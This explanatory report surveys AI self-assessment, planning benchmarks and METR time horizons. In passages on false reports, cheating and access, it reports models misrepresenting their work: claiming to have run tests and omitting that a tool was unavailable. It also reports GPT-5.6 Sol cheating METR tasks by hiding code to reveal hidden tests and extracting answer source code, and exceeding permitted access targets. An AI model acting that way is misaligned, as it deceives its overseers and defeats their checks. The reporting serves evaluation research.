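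Anthropic's models moved the other way during 2026. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so its net score did not change. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, also abstained less often than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower. If the extra guesses are right only half the time, they don't change the score when a wrong answer loses one point and a right answer gains one, but they do net harm wherever an error does more damage than a right answer does good.

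OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators replayed conversations where users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The test does not show whether it made fewer errors because it knew more, abstained more often, or both.

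A model may also judge correctly how sure it is but not tell the user. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model stated an answer confidently although it was unsure.

### Can models predict their own success?

For a system that works independently, knowing whether it can do a job may matter more than knowing a fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this kind of self-knowledge in three experiments on programming tasks.

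The researchers first tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks, having each model estimate its chance of success before trying. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before making its "prediction". Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling them apart. Among Anthropic's Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to tell the tasks apart better, though most of them still did so less well than several Llama and GPT models.

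#### Learning from failure

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each to do one programming task for money. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, and saw the result before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues repeated this sequence 512 times, using tasks chosen so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer or declining every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per offer.

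GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. It kept accepting about as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. It had been better than chance at this from the start, but this ability brought no profit while it accepted nearly every contract. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per offer without any improvement in this ability.

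The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets. All the models remained overconfident. After failing half the time, they still predicted on average that they would succeed more than half the time.

Given the probabilities they stated, the models accepted and declined contracts roughly as a rational, somewhat risk-averse decision maker would. Their risk aversion partly made up for their inflated estimates, because a small drop in stated confidence was enough to make a cautious model decline many more contracts. The repair system that skipped a worthwhile check had the same fault, since it also calculated correctly from a wrong probability.

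#### Confidence during a long task

In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in published software. A model could use its tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered more information about each problem.

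Most models' estimates of their own success did not improve as they worked through a task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Their confidence on the other tasks rose later, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

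More encouragingly, several Sonnet models were much better at telling their successes from their failures when asked to review their submitted work than they had been in the last steps before submitting it. A developer could therefore get a more useful estimate of whether an agent has succeeded by adding a separate review at the end, although by then the agent has already spent its time on the task.

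The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are several releases old by December 2026. Their successors solve far more tasks, which reduces overconfidence even if their predictions stay the same. For example, a model that predicts 95% success becomes nearly calibrated when its actual success rate rises from 60% to 90%. The mixed trends in these experiments give no strong reason to assume that newer models are also better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

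An AI system can forecast world events well and still misjudge its chances of completing its own next task. AI systems competed with the best human forecasters in contests during 2026, which requires sensible probabilities. A system can use polls and past elections to forecast an election, but it needs information about itself to predict how well it will do its own work. Much of the training text on that subject describes older and weaker models.

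### False reports of finished work

More recent tests examined how accurately agents report their work at the end of a job. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as falsely claiming to have run a test or to be still working in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

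Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that the new models wrote dishonest summaries of their coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These are large improvements within a few months, but they are only partly improvements in self-assessment. An agent that wrongly reports success may have misjudged its work, or it may have a record that plainly contradicts its report. For example, if its search tool was unavailable, the agent can see that it never searched. OpenAI accordingly presents both results as evidence about deception. A model that never misreported what it had done could still be sincerely mistaken about whether its code works.

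Users need different checks for invented reports and honest mistakes. Logs of the agent's actions are enough to expose an invented test run. If the agent mistakenly believes its code is correct, the logs won't reveal the error, and somebody has to test the code.

### Access to internal states

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, first published in October 2025, provide the best-known evidence on whether models can access their own internal states. Lindsey added patterns representing particular concepts to a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect and name the concepts. The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did so in only about 20% of trials, even with the pattern added at the strength and point in the network that worked best. Models usually failed to notice weaker patterns, and stronger ones tended to make them ramble about the concept without reporting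 anything unusual.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If the experimenter had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. The text was identical in both conditions, so the model's judgement must have drawn on its earlier internal activity. However, the invented reasons show that models' explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable.

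The models that Singh and colleagues tested often reported tampering that had not taken place, but they did not include the Claude models that Lindsey used. The criticism therefore limits how widely Lindsey's finding applies without overturning it. Even so, a success rate of one in five is far too low for a user to rely on, and noticing a planted concept is a different skill from noticing that an answer is wrong.

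Ackerman's 2025 experiments are closer to ordinary self-assessment. Besides the Delegate Game, where confidence only weakly predicted the choice, Ackerman devised a Second Chance Game. The experimenter gives the model a question it has already answered, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks it to try again. A model that can predict what it would have said should now give a different answer. Some models changed their answers more often than expected by chance.

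Ackerman found stronger evidence of both abilities in models released since early 2024, but the abilities were coarse and appeared only in some settings. They also differed between models of similar general ability, which Ackerman takes as a sign that later training, in which companies shape a model's behaviour, may help develop self-knowledge. If so, larger models will not automatically have better self-knowledge, which fits the uneven trends Barkan and colleagues found.

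### Comparison with people

People are overconfident too, so a system could have the faults described here and still meet a human standard. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, because paying programmers to attempt so many long tasks would have been very expensive. They cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues, who asked people and language models to predict and then rate their own performance on trivia questions and on recognising hand-drawn sketches. The models' confidence judgements were usually about as accurate as people's, or more so.

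The models did worse at adjusting their estimates after a task. People who had done badly tended to lower their estimates, but the models often did not. In the sketch task, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 drawings and recognised fewer than one. Afterwards it estimated that it had recognised more than 14. This was an extreme case, and Google has long since replaced that model. But Cash and colleagues found that many models are more overconfident after a task than before it, as did Xu and colleagues, who tested models on multiple-choice questions.

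Xu and colleagues also found that models adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a question less than people do. People are typically most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones, so people and models may have the same average error in their confidence but make their errors on different questions.

The assessment also depends on which people AI systems are compared with. Google DeepMind's framework uses the median adult, which is not a demanding standard for self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated but a small minority are very well calibrated, and they suggest comparing AI systems with that minority.

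## Can current systems plan when the goal and the rules are given?

The strongest language models can now plan about as well as dedicated planning programs when the goal and the rules are fully stated. A few years ago they failed most such problems. Researchers have mainly tested them on classical planning problems, because nothing in these problems is hidden or left to chance.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a classical planning problem, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be performed, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is performed and the final state meets the goal. A program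 can check this by carrying out the actions one at a time, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible. Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL.

### A problem with three blocks

The best-known classical planning problems come from Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
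| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; the hand is empty |

Suppose block C stands on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

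1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C. All three blocks are now on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Even this small problem requires looking ahead, because a solver that handled the two halves of the goal separately would have to undo the first to complete the second. If it put A on B first, it would have to take A off again to move B. If it put B on C first, A would be stuck under both of them.

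### Why planners need heuristics

A computer could solve a planning problem by trying every sequence of actions, shortest first. But with five possible actions at each step, there are 15,625 sequences of six actions and about 95 trillion of twenty. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a search can avoid repeating work by keeping track of the states it has visited, but the number of states also grows quickly. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, ran this kind of search with a small fixed budget. It failed on 37% of their Blocksworld problems, none of which had more than eight blocks.

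Dedicated planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. One common heuristic is calculated as if actions never undid anything, so the hand stays empty even after it picks up a block. In the example, getting B onto C would then take two actions (pick up B, stack it) and getting A onto B would take three (unstack C, pick up A, stack it). The total of 5 is one less than the true length because it leaves out putting C down. Debnath and colleagues found that this estimate put problems in nearly the right order of difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true plan length, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

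LAMA is the planner that researchers most often compare with language models. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) explains that it combines several heuristics. LAMA accepts any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists.

### Retrieval or planning? The results before 2025

The early results are out of date, but the argument about them shaped later tests. In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced *PlanBench*, a test suite whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. GPT-4 fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests, and the team concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

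Kambhampati's explanation was that language models do "approximate retrieval". On this account, a model recalls plans for similar problems and adapts the wording, without working out what state each action leads to. The resulting plan often reads well but contains an action whose preconditions are not met. He thought models could still suggest ideas to a planner or a checking program, but could not reliably produce correct plans by themselves.

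Mystery Blocksworld tests this explanation by renaming everything. The actions get unrelated names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", but their preconditions and effects stay the same (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). A dedicated planner solves the renamed problem as before, but a model that relies on remembered text about blocks should do much worse.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The model solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only 41.6% of the Mystery problems when shown one worked example. With random names and no example, it solved 37.3%. Fast Downward, a dedicated planner, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took more than a minute.

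Retrieval of familiar plans does not easily explain how o1 solved over a third of the renamed problems. But a system that worked only from the stated rules would have done equally well with the original and changed names, so o1 probably used both retrieval and the rules. Its lower score on the renamed problems is limited evidence against planning, since a person who can plan would also make more mistakes if "attack" meant "pick up".

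### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple renewed the doubts about reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on four puzzles that can grow in size while the rules stay the same. One was Blocksworld and another involved swapping rows of checkers, but most of the dispute concerned the other two:

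- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

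Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that flaws in the experiments explained the results. One flaw was that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which is impossible. Apple has since dropped those items. When Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It did much worse with four or five pairs in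 a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. The models Apple tested had also mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. The criticism is therefore correct, but it does not explain all the failures.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. A solution for 13 disks would not fit, so Apple dropped the puzzles with more than 12. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes at most 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether length was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few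 moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small trial they nearly always succeeded, so they knew the method. But the method is in many textbooks, so the trial is little evidence of whether they could have discovered it.

The failures with a supplied method suggest that models struggle to carry out a long procedure without a slip, which is a different problem from finding a plan. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves in 73% of attempts but 255 moves in only 8%. Accuracy can therefore collapse without any change in how the model reasons. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on the Tower of Hanoi were consistent with small errors building up in this way. Apple's researchers ruled out randomness in word choice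 as the source of these errors, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed it.

If errors are small and independent, a system can correct them along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into tiny steps and decides each one by a vote among several model outputs. It solved without a mistake the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves.

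Apple was therefore right that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures. This finding does not establish the suggested fundamental barrier, and newer models have since produced valid plans far longer than those the models Apple tested failed to produce.

### Comparisons with dedicated planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models and planners the same 360 problems, 45 from each of eight domains. They generated new problems so that no model could have seen the answers, and checked every plan with a program. The models had one attempt and no tools. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The original comparison included GPT-5, and a 2026 revision added newer Gemini models.

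| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planner Scorpion Maidu, which had won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found for an elevator problem.

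Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well when the same pattern of actions repeats. This could mean that the models find a good routine for a whole domain, while a planner searches each problem afresh.

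Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were random. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised domain from the structure of the rules, so memory might have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only retrieve plans.

Planners still have the advantage of running on a single processor core, whereas the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Planners also return only valid plans, while a model's invalid plan can look just like a valid one, so the user has to check it separately. Google has since released Gemini 4, and the scores in the table probably understate what the best models of December 2026 can do.

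### Very large, misleading and impossible problems

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested even larger Blocksworld problems. In one series, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan for some problems in which it had to collect more than 100 blocks from separate towers. LAMA failed or gave increasingly wasteful plans from about 25 blocks. Gemini could also solve a version rewritten as an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking, although it began to fail at smaller sizes.

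The study's abstract describes the model's plans as near-perfect, but the detailed results are weaker. In that series, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%. The best strategy for these problems is simply to uncover each wanted block and then build the tower. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, which breaks that strategy, the model solved as many problems as before but found the shortest plan for only 10%. It seems to have used a good routine without fully adapting it to the change.

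Some names hurt planning more than the random ones that caused only a small loss in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that strong models coped better with game rules written in random strings than with rules written in ordinary words whose usual meanings conflicted with the game. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (November 2026), Obadinma and Zhu exploited this weakness by training a language model to invent the most confusing names it could. These names cut other models' planning success by over 70%, even on fairly easy problems. The models showed some understanding of the renamed rules but still reasoned badly about them.

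Impossible problems are also a useful test, because the right response is to report that no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten among their 50 problems, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck they had removed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller models recognised the impossibility in only 9% of attempts and nearly always proposed a plan anyway. In 1,440 attempts at solvable problems, the models wrongly declared one impossible only once.

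Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They gave 11 open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and found that two separate abilities best explained the pattern of correct answers. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging which states can ever be reached and which steps every successful plan must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second, which is needed to recognise that a goal is out of reach.

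Neither study tested the leading models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning, and the largest in Huang's study had 27 billion parameters. Evaluators should still test newer models on impossible problems, because a high score on solvable ones would not reveal this weakness. In the repair example, a system with this weakness would keep replacing parts in a machine that nobody could fix.

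### Letting a planner do the search

A model can translate a request into a formal problem and have a planner or another solver find the plan. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) compared this approach with direct planning on tasks with 5 to 100 steps, some of which could run at the same time. Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate was 17% when it planned directly and 98% with the best method of formalising the task. At 100 steps, the rates were 0% and 94%. GPT-5 mini improved less, from an average of 41% to 86%, and even with a solver it succeeded on only 41% of the 100-step tasks.

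The translation can itself introduce errors. When models turned a correct structured description of each task into PDDL, the final answers were right only 64% to 78% of the time. A planner guarantees that its plan fits the formal problem, but it cannot detect when that problem differs from what the user wanted.

A model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain. In *GenePlan* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly varied and improved such programs. They scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 means plans as short as the best known, while Fast Downward scored 0.93 with a 30-minute limit. GPT-4o was much worse at writing working programs when the meaningful names were removed. The names' meanings helped it find a strategy, which the program could then apply without the model.

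Combining a model with formal methods also helps with renamed problems. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, planning directly, solved 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and none of those with renamed terms. The EvoPlan system, using the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved all the ordinary problems, all those with random names and 77% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. Part of the improvement may come from the newer model.

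Shojaee and colleagues would not count solving these puzzles with tools as planning by the system, at least when testing reasoning. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. Burnell and colleagues would count it, because they treat built-in tools as part of the system.

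For AGI, the second view is more convincing if the system itself recognises that a planner would help, describes the problem correctly, and revises the description when the plan turns out wrong. Such a system resembles a site manager, who is still planning when they use scheduling software. If developers have already decided which problems go to the planner and how to describe them, the system's success depends partly on their judgement and may not carry over to a new kind of task.

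A planner can help only with problems that someone has formalised. A request to organise a good conference doesn't include a list of possible actions or a goal that a program can check, so the system has to supply both before the planner can search for a plan.

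## Can current systems carry a plan through long and loosely specified work?

Current systems can complete very long tasks if a program can check the work along the way. They are much less reliable when the goal is vague, feedback comes slowly, or the work depends on facts that nobody has written down.

A conference takes months to organise, and drawing up the first schedule is a small part of the job. If the conference is meant to be affordable for students, the organiser still has to keep to that aim in the tenth week, when a hotel offers a grander room at twice the price. They also have to track which speakers have accepted and which invoices are due, notice that a caterer who has not replied for three weeks is probably not coming, and find another without moving the date. Blocksworld requires much less of this, because every action has exactly the effect that the rules specify.

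Lassiter and Bent discuss part of this problem under "temporal coherence", a system's ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. This is difficult for a language model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the software running the model has to store notes or summaries of earlier work, and the agent may lose whatever those records leave out.

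The best models now seem to cope well with long, loosely specified work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found that it could work on one job for several days, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Latent.Space and Mollick both had early access to the model, and Huxiu cautions that nearly all the favourable examples come from such testers or from OpenAI's partners.

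### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the job. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Error correction changes these numbers a great deal. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and catches and repairs a share c of its errors in time, its chance of completing n steps is

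(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e at 1%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors can therefore do jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate, which is one reason self-assessment matters so much in long work.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when an agent cannot detect or undo its errors. An agent that misunderstands the assignment at the first step will check the other 99 steps against the wrong goal and miss the mistake. It also cannot take back an email or a payment. The MAKER system completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi by voting on each one, but voting worked because every move had a single right answer, which is rare in office work.

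### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of long work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The version released in January 2026 has 228.
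2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours. For the other tasks, METR relies on estimates by experts or on times from its own quality checks.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and has people review any runs that look like cheating.
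4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

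A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair reveals a new fault.

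The table's figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate, which Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) after joining METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
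| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

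A September 2026 Huxiu article reports time horizons for GPT-6 Astra of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. It describes these as the time the model can work independently, a misreading that METR warns against. METR's log of estimates ends in May, four months before Astra's release, and contains no figure for it. The 12 hours match the estimate for Opus 4.6, so Huxiu may have attributed an older model's results to Astra.

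A drop from a 50% time horizon of 12 hours to an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes would be too large for compounding slips alone to explain, whichever model the figures describe. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% time horizon of almost 4 hours. A much shorter 80% horizon suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR observed this with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have spread the failures more evenly. On the tasks it always failed, GPT-5 probably lacked a necessary skill or repeated the same mistake, so trying again would not help.

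### Criticisms of the method

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and they don't require negotiating with a colleague or guessing what a client wants. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

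The human times are also uncertain, and the likely errors go in both directions. METR thinks its times are too long for a person who already knows the project, since its professionals start with little context. An eight-hour time horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an established employee. But *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that the averages include only people who succeeded. If three people attempt a task and only one finishes, in four hours, METR records four hours even though the task would take a typical expert longer. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

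*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's time horizon, so it does not change the growth rate. However, METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which could distort the trend as well. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

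The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the usual assumption that equal multiples of time add equal difficulty holds fairly well, so this criticism affects the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

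The tasks are also now too easy to measure the strongest models well. In a March post, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

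Cheating is partly a planning problem, because an agent may cheat when its legitimate plan fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. The model Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the target it was allowed to access in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and one demanding task that involved training a small language model quickly. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where success can be checked automatically.

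### A long task with a checkable answer

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026, is an extreme example of long work. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The AGI Society notes that the agents used an internal model stronger than Astra. OpenAI then used Astra to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

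The run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. This doesn't show that the model has a time horizon of a century, because agents can search for a proof in parallel and discard the attempts that fail. But the steps of a proof depend on one another, so the run was not a set of 10,000 separate small tasks.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of work. The statement to be proved stays the same, so a system is unlikely to lose track of the goal. A computer can also reject a faulty argument before anything else depends on it, which makes the share of repaired errors in the formula close to 1. With such a check, thousands of failed attempts waste only computing time.

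The choice of a promising method is harder to check, and people may have contributed to it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Office and professional work

Astra does much worse on some office tasks than on mathematics. The AGI Society lists the scores OpenAI published in September 2026:

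| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 41.4% |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the best scores in December may well be higher. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because designers choose how hard to make each benchmark. An agent can fail an office task by misreading a screen or overlooking a rule, so a low score is not necessarily evidence of poor planning. Progress has been quick in at least one of these areas. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and scored 65.7%.

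None of these scores settles whether Astra meets the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026).

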